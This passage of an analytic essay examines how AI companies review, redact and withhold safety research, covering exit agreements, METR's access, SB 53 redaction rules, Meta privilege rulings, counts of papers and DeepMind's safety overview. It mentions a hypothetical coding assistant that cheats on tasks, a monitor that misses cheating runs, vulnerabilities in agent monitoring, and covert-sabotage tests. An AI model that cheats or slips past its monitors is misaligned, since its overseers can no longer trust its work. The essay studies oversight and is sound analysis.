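Anthropic's stated policy depends on a distinction between safety and capability research that is often unclear. Suppose the company with the imaginary coding assistant finds a way to train it to cheat less. The assistant becomes safer, but also a better product because it finishes more tasks properly. A reviewer at Anthropic could treat a paper on this method as safety research and publish it, or as capability research and keep it private. Nicholas Carlini joined Anthropic expecting it to publish its safety research, but the company is not known to have published rules for deciding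 which papers count in such cases, or a way for authors to appeal.

### Exit terms and departures

Anthropic has also used non-disparagement agreements. In the summer of 2024, soon after Vox exposed OpenAI's exit terms, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had asked at least one employee to sign a similar agreement and keep it secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that some severance agreements had included such clauses and that their routine use conflicted with the company's mission. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had begun removing them from its standard terms.

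McCandlish also said that people who had signed the agreements were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns. This dealt with the secrecy, the worst feature of the old terms. But the promise not to enforce was narrower than a full release. A former employee who wanted to complain that reviewers had spoiled an economics paper, for example, could not be sure it applied.

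No former Anthropic researcher is publicly known to have accused the company of blocking or softening a paper. The best-known departure of 2026 was Jacob Coxon's, over a different issue. He resigned in September with a public warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity, according to a Wall Street Journal story republished by the Hindustan Times. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other industry leaders later endorsed slowing the most advanced AI research.

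The lack of complaints about publication is some evidence that Anthropic treats its authors better than Google did in 2020, but it is limited because Anthropic is younger and fewer people have left it. Someone who signed one of the older agreements may also prefer not to rely on the company's promise.

### "Employee-like access" for METR

Anthropic let a METR staff member work inside the company for three weeks to test some of its systems for monitoring its internal agents. METR reported in March 2026 that the staff member had found several new vulnerabilities.

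In October Anthropic announced a much broader agreement. It promised METR staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware, and internal tools and systems.

The agreement makes sharing the default, so employees do not need permission for each conversation. The exceptions include model architectures, which the company said had a high risk of leaking.

The exclusion of architectures could still prevent METR from checking an important safety claim about a model. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to confirm that Opus 4 did not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible word and the next. Anthropic could answer the same question about a future model without describing its design, but METR might need to see the architecture to verify the answer. The announcement, as reported, does not specify how much employees may disclose when answering such questions.

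Better access also does not guarantee a more informative public report, as Anthropic's heavy cuts to METR's November assessment showed.

### What the laws require

Anthropic set its own rules for redaction until California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to closely resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, but Meta has refused.

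The main duties in California and New York apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The EU duties below apply to models that the AI Act classifies as posing systemic risk.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises risk assessments and outside testing | Much the same documents | Summaries of the framework and model report, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
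| Regulators receive | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months, and reports of serious incidents | Similar filings, with incidents reported within 72 hours | The full framework and model report |
| Grounds for withholding text from the public | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with other laws | Closely follows California | Protecting safeguards or sensitive commercial information |
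| Explanation of redactions | The company must describe their character and justification as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full text for five years | Closely follows California | None required in the public version |

The European code accepts a vaguer commercial reason for withholding text from the public, but the EU's AI Office receives the full documents, except for redactions required by national security law. California requires a better public explanation, but its regulator does not receive the missing text unless an investigator asks for it. The summaries of internal risks that California receives are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders see neither the summaries nor the assessments behind them.

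None of the three requires a company to publish its staff's research papers. If the company with the imaginary coding assistant blocked the paper on its monitor, the law might still require it to disclose part of the finding, depending on whether the monitor's failures were part of an assessment of catastrophic risk. If they were, SB 53 would require a summary of the results, but the company would decide how much detail to include. It could leave out a number without explaining why, because leaving something out of a summary doesn't count as a redaction.

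SB 53 limits how misleading a summary can be by prohibiting developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, although it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A violation could be hard to establish. Anthropic's claim about its 16 survey participants was inaccurate, but a court might consider one miscounted answer immaterial, and Anthropic itself told METR what the employee had said.

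### California's test applied to one redaction

Anthropic redacted part of its comparison of Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. The redaction is a useful test of SB 53 because it appears next to a claim that METR questioned. Anthropic wrote that the differences between the models were small enough to rule out dramatic changes in their abilities or reasoning styles. A footnote reads, "Some content redacted here for intellectual property protection."

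SB 53's redaction rules may not have applied to Anthropic's sabotage report. They cover documents that a company publishes to comply with the Act, and Anthropic wrote the report to meet its own commitments. The rules would apply if Anthropic also relied on the report for the risk summaries that SB 53 requires with a new model. Otherwise, they are only a standard for judging the report.

A redaction must also rest on a permitted ground. California's list includes trade secrets but not "intellectual property". State law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Information that was merely awkward to reveal would not qualify. Details of how Anthropic trained its latest model normally would, but there is some doubt because METR found that one passage contained no intellectual property, and that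 could be the passage containing these details. Even then, the details might legally be a trade secret, as a list of customers can be.

The redaction must also be necessary, and Anthropic could probably have withheld less. Elsewhere in the report, it warns readers not to apply its conclusions to a later model trained with at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic could have used the same threshold here and said whether Opus 4.6 was trained with more or less than five times as many episodes as Opus 4.5. That would have given readers a limit without an exact figure, and Anthropic had already disclosed that it had scaled up this kind of training "by a large factor". The company could reply that even a limit would help competitors estimate its methods.

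The footnote's main weakness is that it gives a reason for the redaction, but readers cannot tell from it whether a number, a training method or a comparison of test results is missing. A better version might read: "We have withheld figures comparing the scale of training for the two models, because competitors could use them to infer our methods." This wording would reveal no secret and would warn readers that the missing figures bear on the claim beside them.

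The redaction probably has a valid ground, but the footnote does not clearly meet the requirement to describe the redaction's character. No court is known to have decided how much detail the description needs.

### Employees who report dangers

SB 53 also protects employees who disclose what a company has withheld, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

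A developer may not use a contract or internal policy to prevent these disclosures, so publication review cannot stop a covered researcher from taking a serious finding to the attorney general. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern. The special protection does not cover disclosures to journalists, METR or a conference audience. It would probably not protect an economist whose paper on job losses was blocked, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of law to the government.

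The RAISE Act does not add a similar protection. New York's general labour law protects current and former employees who tell a supervisor or public body about a suspected violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That could include people at an AI company who do not work on safety.

Under the European code, one sign of a healthy company is that it does not retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. The EU's whistleblower directive is stronger because it is law, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act.

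During the 2025 pilot, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had raised a whistleblowing complaint about the risk report or the documents behind it. METR wrote that Anthropic said its whistleblowing policies applied to the report and it had received no reports that it had broken its own safety policy on sabotage. It would be useful for other evaluators to ask the same question, but a company can only count the complaints it knows about, and an employee may go straight to the attorney general. California also exempts those disclosures from public records requests.

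## Court and congressional records on legal review at Meta

Most of the public evidence about legal review at Meta concerns research on children and teenagers using social media and virtual reality, not research on AI models. It is still relevant because Meta also develops frontier AI, and because lawsuits have revealed in unusual detail how its lawyers dealt with researchers. At other AI companies, outsiders have mostly had to infer what lawyers did from leaked emails and changes in wording.

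### The ruling in Washington, D.C.

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 over harm to teenagers' mental health. Meta handed over documents for the case but later took back four, citing attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications about legal advice. Judge Yvonne Williams read the four privately and ruled on 23 October 2025 that Meta had to return them.

The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of related lawsuits in California. In them, Meta's researchers told each other what lawyers had advised. Williams wrote in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* that the lawyers had explicitly told researchers to "remove," "block," "limit" and "update" their research, and to button it up.

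Privilege does not protect communications that further a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. To use this exception, the District had to show only probable cause, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable and prudent person to believe the exception applied. Williams found that the District had met this standard, because the lawyers gave their advice to limit Meta's liability while related lawsuits were under way. She noted in a footnote that she had not decided whether Meta actually used the advice to commit a crime, fraud or misconduct.

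Meta disagreed with the ruling. It called the conversations "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). That reply leaves open whether researchers reworded findings or dropped planned studies.

Williams did side with Meta on another point. In 2021 Meta's president of global affairs publicly denied that the company hid research it had commissioned. The District argued that Meta could not say this and also keep contrary evidence secret. Williams held that the statement did not give up the privilege, because it disclosed no legal advice and Meta had not made it to gain an advantage in court. Under this reasoning, a company can deny hiding research and still withhold privileged messages that might show whether the denial is true.

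### Other courts and the appeal

In January 2026, Williams refused to reconsider and said Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). The same month, a federal court in California reached the opposite result on the same four documents, in a ruling that Berman (2026) quotes at length in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*.

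| Documents | Williams's reading | The federal court's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Lawyers advised removing parts of the research that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them | Researchers discussed possible changes to a study proposal, but by one researcher's account the wording "ultimately" stayed |
| 3 | Lawyers tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk from lawsuits | Researchers discussed redesigning the study with lawyers, and nobody told them to destroy or alter evidence |
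| 4 | Lawyers gave advice on a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content | Lawyers suggested several changes to the slides, and the slides changed, but earlier versions survive |

The federal court's main reason was that Meta had kept the earlier versions. It ordered Meta to produce them so that the plaintiffs could compare the texts. The plaintiffs could try again if the earlier versions turned out not to exist. In May the court also ordered Meta to produce the original slide deck but kept the lawyers' messages confidential, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

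A state court in Los Angeles also ruled for Meta. It held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on the direction of future research, on how to characterise it, and on "whether research findings should be made public" (quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States*, 2026). The company still must not destroy evidence about the research or conceal it in litigation. Opponents may point out that a company never published a study, but the legal advice behind that decision is privileged.

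The courts applied different law and disagreed about whether the lawyers' conduct amounted to misconduct, but neither disputed that lawyers had discussed changes to research with the people doing it. That point is more useful for understanding publication review than the dispute over fraud. The federal ruling does weaken one part of the case against Meta, because lawyers' advice to cut a passage did less damage if the passage stayed in.

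Meta also asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to overturn Williams's orders, and the court declined on 16 July 2026. It said it could step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to further a fraud, as quoted in MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). That test is very hard to meet, so the decision does not mean that the appeal judges would have ruled as Williams did.

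In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The settlement also included Washington, D.C., according to The Indian Express (*Meta misled users about Facebook data practices, New Mexico jury finds*). It is unclear how the settlement affected the dispute over the four documents, none of which is known to have been published in full.

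### What staff told Congress about virtual reality

In September 2025, The Washington Post reported that two current and two former Meta employees had given Congress documents alleging that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. According to the newspaper, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive topics, including children and harassment, about six weeks after former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal studies in 2021.

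The reported changes gave researchers two ways to reduce legal risk. They could involve lawyers in a study so that privilege would protect their communications, or they could describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". The vaguer wording resembles Google's edits to the 2020 paper on memorised training data, when lawyers objected to "breach" and "sensitive". Involving lawyers goes further because it affects who can see the researchers' discussions as well as how the study reads.

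One of the former employees, Jason Sattizahn, said that his manager had told him to delete a recording of an interview in Germany. In it, a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Meta replied that privacy rules require companies to delete data collected without a parent's consent from children under 13. That could justify deleting the recording, but a research report could still say that a family had described such an incident without identifying anyone.

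Meta said the employees' examples had been stitched together to support a false narrative. It pointed out that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies related to Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, on social issues including young people's safety. This is good evidence against a general ban on such research. Lawyers' influence would be easier to judge if Meta also gave the number of proposals it had rejected and the number it had approved only after changes.

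A Meta data analyst defended keeping user research private, telling a Tennessee jury that a famous leak had shown him how such research could be "misinterpreted and misrepresented," according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. People do misread small internal surveys, but if a company publishes nothing, outsiders see only the studies that leakers choose to release.

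Sattizahn's allegations came up again in August 2026, during the states' trial against Meta in Oakland. The plaintiffs wanted him to testify that company lawyers had pushed him to change his findings, and Meta objected that those conversations were privileged. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude his testimony entirely, though she doubted that virtual-reality research was relevant to a case about Facebook and Instagram, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). The settlement ended the trial five days later.

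### How privilege can shield a study

Suppose the company with the imaginary coding assistant expects customers to sue because the assistant has damaged their software. The company's chief lawyer asks the safety team to measure how often the monitor misses cheating, so that she can advise on the company's legal position. The results can then become harder to obtain in several steps:

1. The researchers send their drafts to the lawyer and mark them as privileged. The label does not decide the question, but it tells the company's legal team to hold the drafts back.
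2. The customers sue and ask for every document about the monitor. The company enters the report on a privilege log, an index of withheld documents. The customers see a line such as "analysis prepared at the request of counsel", but not the finding that the monitor missed 31% of cheating runs.
3. The customers can challenge the entry, but they have to argue about a document they haven't read. A judge may agree to read it privately.
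4. The customers can still ask how often the monitor failed, since privilege protects communications and not the underlying facts. They need to know what to ask for, however, and a separate protection for material prepared for litigation may cover the lawyer's study itself.
5. The researchers cannot waive the privilege, because it belongs to the company. Publishing the study could waive it, which gives the lawyer a new reason to block a paper.

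The claim to protection is weaker when a lawyer only supervises or comments on research that the company would have done anyway. Gonzalez Rogers said she considered a lawyer's comments on ongoing research to be business advice, which is not protected. She gave the example of a report, "A", that is revised into "A1" on a lawyer's confidential instruction. The researcher can generally testify about what was in A, even if the instruction stays secret.

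That testimony would help a court, but the public would benefit only if the case reached a hearing and the judge left the evidence unsealed. Until then, scientists who read A1 would have no reason to suspect that A existed.

Disputes over privilege also take time. Atkins (2026) reported in *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* that plaintiffs in the California litigation complained that Meta had produced more than 73,841 documents it had previously listed on privilege logs, months after the deadline for gathering facts. In September 2026 a judge ordered Meta to check its claims on another 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had cited a "culture of privilege abuse" and Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv," the abbreviation used on the logs (Atkins, in *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*). The hats may only have been an office joke, but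 the order shows that the judge would not rely on Meta's original labels.

There are good reasons to protect lawyers' advice on research. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice argued that lawyers routinely stop employees from presenting one person's speculation as the company's conclusion, or from writing "this is negligence" in a note. If opponents could read all such advice, companies might stop asking for it and miss warnings that a product breaks the law. This justifies keeping the lawyer's comments confidential, but not withholding the measurements, which the researchers could have made without a lawyer.

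*Meta's Legal Team Abandoned Its Ethical Duties*, published in the newsletter After Babel, goes too far when it likens Meta's lawyers to tobacco industry lawyers. It says tobacco lawyers intimidated scientists and advised companies to destroy documents. The California courts found no evidence of destruction in connection with the four Meta documents. The more limited comparison, that both industries used privilege to keep unwelcome research private, has better support.

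### The extra review at FAIR

There is much less evidence about Meta's AI papers. It comes mainly from Huang and Weinberg's October 2025 report of an additional review at Meta's FAIR laboratory. In response, Meta denied that it had prevented researchers from publishing.

The published accounts do not say who the reviewers are, what they can ask authors to change, or whether the rule has a time limit, as Google DeepMind's reported embargo did. The reported motive was competitive, not legal. A reviewer worried about rivals would look harder at a more efficient training method than at evidence that a product hurts people, which would most concern a lawyer worried about lawsuits.

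No FAIR researcher is known to have publicly named a safety paper that the new review blocked or changed. Meta has also allowed some outside scrutiny, letting METR examine its internal AI agents for the *Frontier Risk Report*.

### How far the Meta evidence applies to AI safety papers

The court records apply best to research on products that people already use. A study of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm in teenagers raises almost the same legal problem as a study of Instagram, because an injured user could rely on it in court. No obvious plaintiff could use a paper on whether some future model might escape human control, so lawyers have less reason to interfere with it. The hypothetical paper on the failing monitor carries an intermediate legal risk, since customers might sue over damage that the monitor should have prevented.

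The four Meta documents concern a study proposal, its design and a presentation for executives, and none is a draft of a scientific paper. They are therefore better evidence that lawyers shape what a company learns about its products than that lawyers cut material from finished papers. The closest equivalents at AI companies may be the internal tests behind a system card or risk report. If a lawyer narrows such a test before it begins, the excluded results are never produced, so a later reviewer cannot redact them.

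Meta may look worse than its competitors partly because most American states have sued it and obtained its records. Other AI developers use privilege too. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) reports that OpenAI first said it had deleted certain training datasets because it was not using them, then claimed privilege when authors asked for details about that reason. That dispute was about pirated books, but a developer could also claim privilege if someone sued it over a safety failure.

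The Meta records cannot show how often lawyers intervene in AI safety research at any company, including Meta. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over its containment of experimental systems could produce more direct evidence, especially if the state asks for early drafts and test plans as well as final reports.

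## What counts of published papers can and cannot show

The Meta court records concern a handful of studies, and most other evidence about publication review comes from individual papers or people. A count of papers can cover everything companies release. If reviewers regularly stop research on awkward subjects, companies should publish less on those subjects than universities do.

However, a count of published papers can miss many restrictions. If the company with the imaginary coding assistant blocked the paper on its failing monitor, its total for the year would fall by one, which nobody would notice. A delayed paper is counted in a later total, and a softened or redacted paper usually counts the same as an untouched one. Even heavy blocking could escape notice, because if reviewers stopped one paper in ten on every subject, each subject's share of the total would stay the same.

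### Company and university papers compared

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or one of six American universities. With the help of an AI model, it identifies 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities, and sorts them into eight categories. Most of its figures adjust for authorship, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

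Companies focused on training models to behave as intended and on testing them, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. But safety and reliability made up 16% of companies' papers on generative AI, compared with 12% of universities', so companies do not seem reluctant to publish on safety in general.

To find neglected subjects, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks in everyday use, such as "misinformation" and "clinician". About 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers matched, compared with 6% of the universities'. Overall, universities produced about 2.3 papers for every company paper. The last column below uses that ratio to calculate how many papers companies would have published on each subject if they had divided their work among subjects as universities did.

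| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Company papers at the overall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| Accuracy, including false statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 12 |
| Behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Commercial uses, including advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 6 |
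| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these risks. Their evidence is strongest for medicine, misinformation and finance. The gap in medicine has an innocent explanation, since Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington have medical schools and AI companies do not. It is harder to explain why the companies published so few papers on misinformation.

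Companies published about twice as many papers on accuracy as the overall ratio would predict, even though chatbots that make things up are a well-known embarrassment. This is some evidence against the idea that reviewers suppress whatever embarrasses the company. Companies also published about as many papers as expected on flattery and persuasion.

A keyword search can identify a paper's subject but not whether its results are good or bad for the company. A paper that presents a fix for false statements counts the same as one that measures how often a product makes them. Editing can also remove a paper from the count. If a lawyer cuts the discussion of copyright, as happened to Google's 2020 paper on memorised training data, the search may no longer count the paper as one on copyright. With only two company papers on copyright, one such edit would change the count considerably.

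The dataset has gaps too. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, where companies publish many of their test results, and did not collect papers from Meta's own website. They included only an early version of one of OpenAI's most cited papers and recorded no citations for it.

The researchers found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. Stricter review could explain this decline. The researchers mention the Financial Times report that DeepMind was holding back papers for competitive reasons, but also point out that the laboratory had taken on building Gemini. Scientists who spend their time on a product write fewer papers, even if reviewers approve every one. Separating the two causes would require knowing how many drafts staff submitted for review each year.

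### Other reasons for a gap

A company can publish little on a topic even if its reviewers block nothing. Companies hire people to work on the problems they want solved, and many researchers choose an employer whose interests match their own. A laboratory that employs fifty specialists in training methods and one in misinformation will publish mostly on training methods. Strauss and colleagues suggest that commercial incentives and a long-standing concern with existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, both steer companies away from everyday harms.

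Universities are a poor standard of comparison because companies have records of how people use their chatbots, which outside researchers mostly lack. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction to AI systems or relationships with them. Universities may have lacked the data, while companies may have feared lawsuits or never taken up the subject. Comparing the two groups on these topics would show no gap, even if a company had blocked several studies.

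Two counts of conference papers suggest that some gaps exist across the field. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that only ten of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 dealt with threats to users' thinking and mental health, such as addiction and loss of skills. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they overtook papers on AI ethics. Both counts include papers from outside the companies, so company reviewers cannot be the whole explanation, but they could be part of it because academics often follow the companies' lead. In Strauss and colleagues' dataset, the five companies' papers had received about 120,000 citations, while the universities' papers had received 79,000 even though there were many more of them.

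The two conference counts also give different sizes for the field. *Brainrot* puts safety at more than 2,000 papers in 2025, or about 12% of the total, while *Whose Safety?* gives a figure of 6.4%. The counts cover different conferences and define safety differently. These choices can easily change a total by more than publication review would.

In an older study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to take unpublished research into account. They found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving the use of human feedback in training, and 19 were about interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's internal numbers mean. One was about deliberately building deceptive models to study them, and none were about the risks of AI systems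 interacting with each other or about controlling models that might be working against their developers.

Because companies might keep some safety research private, Delaney and colleagues also asked what companies stood to gain from each kind of work, considering reputation, regulation and whether the research would make products more useful. Human feedback research can make products more useful, since the technique that makes a chatbot less offensive also makes it more helpful. That could explain the 31 papers on human feedback even if companies withheld no research.

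Counts of published papers make it easy to confuse companies' incentives to do research with their willingness to publish it. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish, while some robustness research, such as work on resisting attacks, could help attackers. They found 19 papers on interpretability and ten on robustness. The difference may reflect what the companies studied, what they published, or both.

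The study is now out of date. By February 2026, for example, Anthropic was reporting its SHADE-Arena tests of covert sabotage, a category that had no papers in 2024. A subject can be missing because researchers have not got to it yet. The 2024 totals are also small enough for a few papers to matter, and the researchers had to correct an earlier version after faulty code left out some relevant ones.

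### Transparency indices

Transparency indices grade what companies disclose instead of counting papers. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average was 41, down 17 points from the previous year.

That fall exaggerates how much the companies changed. The index had replaced some indicators and made others harder to satisfy. It also added four companies with scores between 14 and 32, and without them the average would have been about 50. Still, Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. A stronger sign of declining openness is that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report about themselves, compared with 74% the year before. Anthropic did not prepare one, so the researchers gathered the information.

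The index covers matters such as training data, model design and how people use the models. How much a company discloses about these does not show whether it blocks papers by its staff.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) comes closer to research because it grades information sharing, among other things. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that seven outside reviewers relied largely on public material, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Reviewers working from public material cannot lower a company's grade over a study they don't know exists. They may even think worse of a company that publishes a damaging result than of one that keeps it private.

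### What a full count showed in medicine

Medicine has a better way to detect missing research. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts that the psychologist Robert Rosenthal coined the term "file drawer problem" in 1979 for researchers' tendency to publish positive results and put the rest away. Rosenthal later co-authored *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008), which measured the problem in antidepressant research by comparing medical journals with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

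Drug companies must register a trial with the FDA if they intend to use it to get a drug approved. They specify in advance what they will measure and how they will analyse it, and they later submit the results. Turner and colleagues could therefore use the FDA's files to list 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, whether or not the results had appeared in a journal.

| FDA's reading of the trial | Appeared as positive | Appeared as not positive | Never appeared | Total |
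|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| Total | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) to be positive. Journals published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive.

Missing trials and changed messages both contributed to the difference. If all the published articles had agreed with the FDA, 37 of the 51 (73%) would have been positive. The missing trials raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and the 11 articles with a changed message raised it to 94%. A small number of misleading articles can therefore distort the record nearly as much as a larger number of missing ones. If all 74 trials had appeared and only those 11 articles had changed the message, the rate would have been 66%.

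In those 11 trials, the outcome the company had chosen in advance showed no significant benefit. The articles highlighted a different, positive result as if it were the main one. Nine articles left out the original outcome, and two gave it less prominence.

When Turner and colleagues combined the trials, the drugs still worked better than a placebo, but the benefit reported in journals was about a third too large. Selective publication of AI safety research could have a similar effect. For example, a monitor might catch some cheating, as the published papers reported, but much less than readers believed.

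Even with this complete count, Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and authors had failed to submit the unpublished articles or journals had rejected them. Rejection is less of an excuse for AI companies, because they can post a paper on their own websites if a conference turns it down.

Reporting later improved. A follow-up study, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), examined 30 trials of four newer drugs. Of the 15 that were not positive, seven (47%) had been published in a form that agreed with the FDA, up from 11% for the older drugs by the follow-up's slightly different count. In the meantime, leading journals had made registration a condition of publication, and a 2007 law had required companies to register many trials publicly. The researchers think these rules played a major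 role, but acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of the improvement anyway. Enforcement was weak, with more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

### What AI research would need for the same test

To repeat the comparison, outsiders would need a list of safety studies that companies had begun, made before anyone knew the results and naming each study's main measurement. The company with the imaginary coding assistant might register a study of what share of cheating runs its monitor misses. Outsiders could then ask why if no paper appeared, or see that the main question had changed if the paper emphasised the monitor's speed instead.

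A register alone would not reveal every case in which a paper's message was changed. Turner and colleagues also had the FDA's analysis of each trial, so they knew what the published papers should have reported. An AI register would need a regulator or other outside body to receive the results, including unpublished ones. The EU's AI Office already receives model reports from companies that follow the European code of practice, but each report covers a model, so these reports are a poor substitute for a list of studies that includes abandoned ones.

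Deciding what counts as a study would also be difficult. A drug trial takes months and involves patients, while an AI researcher may run dozens of small experiments in a week. Requiring an entry for each would produce a list too long to use. A narrower rule could cover only tests that a company intends to use as evidence that a model is safe to release, but companies could still run an informal trial first and register only the tests they expected the model to pass. Entries about biological weapons or unreleased models could stay sealed for a time, as long as an outside body held them.

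Turner and colleagues recommend Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's question and methods and makes a preliminary decision to publish before the researchers have any results. By 2021, more than 300 journals in various fields had adopted this system or offered it as an option. A company could still withdraw an AI paper from such a journal, but the editors would know that the study existed.

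Strauss and colleagues propose access to data instead of a register. Companies would let approved academics see limited samples of records from AI systems in use, and accredited auditors could see more under non-disclosure agreements. Outsiders could then do some of the studies that companies had avoided or blocked, though they would not know which studies those were.

A company could also publish figures on its publication review without waiting for a register. It could report the number of safety papers that staff submitted each year and the numbers that reviewers approved without changes, delayed for more than three months, and blocked. Readers could then see how often reviewers intervened, though not how important each edit was or whether staff censored themselves, and the company would not have to disclose the contents of any paper.

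## What review does to a company's overview of its own safety plans

Few people outside the field would read a register of safety studies, or the studies themselves. Many rely instead on a long overview in which a company sets out its whole approach to the safety of advanced AI. The company chooses which research to summarise and which of its own practices to describe, and publication review can affect both choices.

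Google DeepMind released an overview of its safety plans on 2 April 2025, the day after the Financial Times reported the laboratory's embargo on some papers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how DeepMind hopes to stop AGI from seriously harming humanity. It has 30 authors, including Shane Legg, and its main text is 108 pages long.

### What the overview covers

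Shah and colleagues sort the dangers into four groups. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately gets an AI system to do harm. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. Mistakes are harms the system causes without realising it. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

The plan deals only with misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, DeepMind would test each model for dangerous abilities, restrict access to any model that has them, and test its own safeguards by attacking them. To prevent misalignment, it would use AI systems to help people judge work that is too difficult for them to judge alone, and train models on those judgements. In case a model is misaligned anyway, DeepMind would also monitor and restrict each one as a company would an employee who might be a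 spy.

DeepMind bases its safety plan on five assumptions. It expects developers to keep using roughly today's methods, and it sees no reason for AI to stop improving at the human level. It is unsure when very powerful systems will arrive but finds 2030 plausible. It thinks AI could speed up AI research, including research on AI's own successors. Finally, it assumes that abilities will not jump suddenly without a matching jump in computing power or research effort. The plan depends heavily on this last assumption, because DeepMind expects to find and fix problems as models improve.

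### Whom it speaks for

Shah and colleagues say in their introduction that the paper lays out "Google DeepMind's approach". Google DeepMind (2025) announced it as "our views", and Google (2025) repeated the phrase on its corporate blog the next day. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside survey of safety research, lists the paper as the laboratory's public alignment agenda.

Rohin Shah said at the start of his interview with 80,000 Hours that the opinions were his alone. Rob Wiblin replied that an official version might sound more like a press release.

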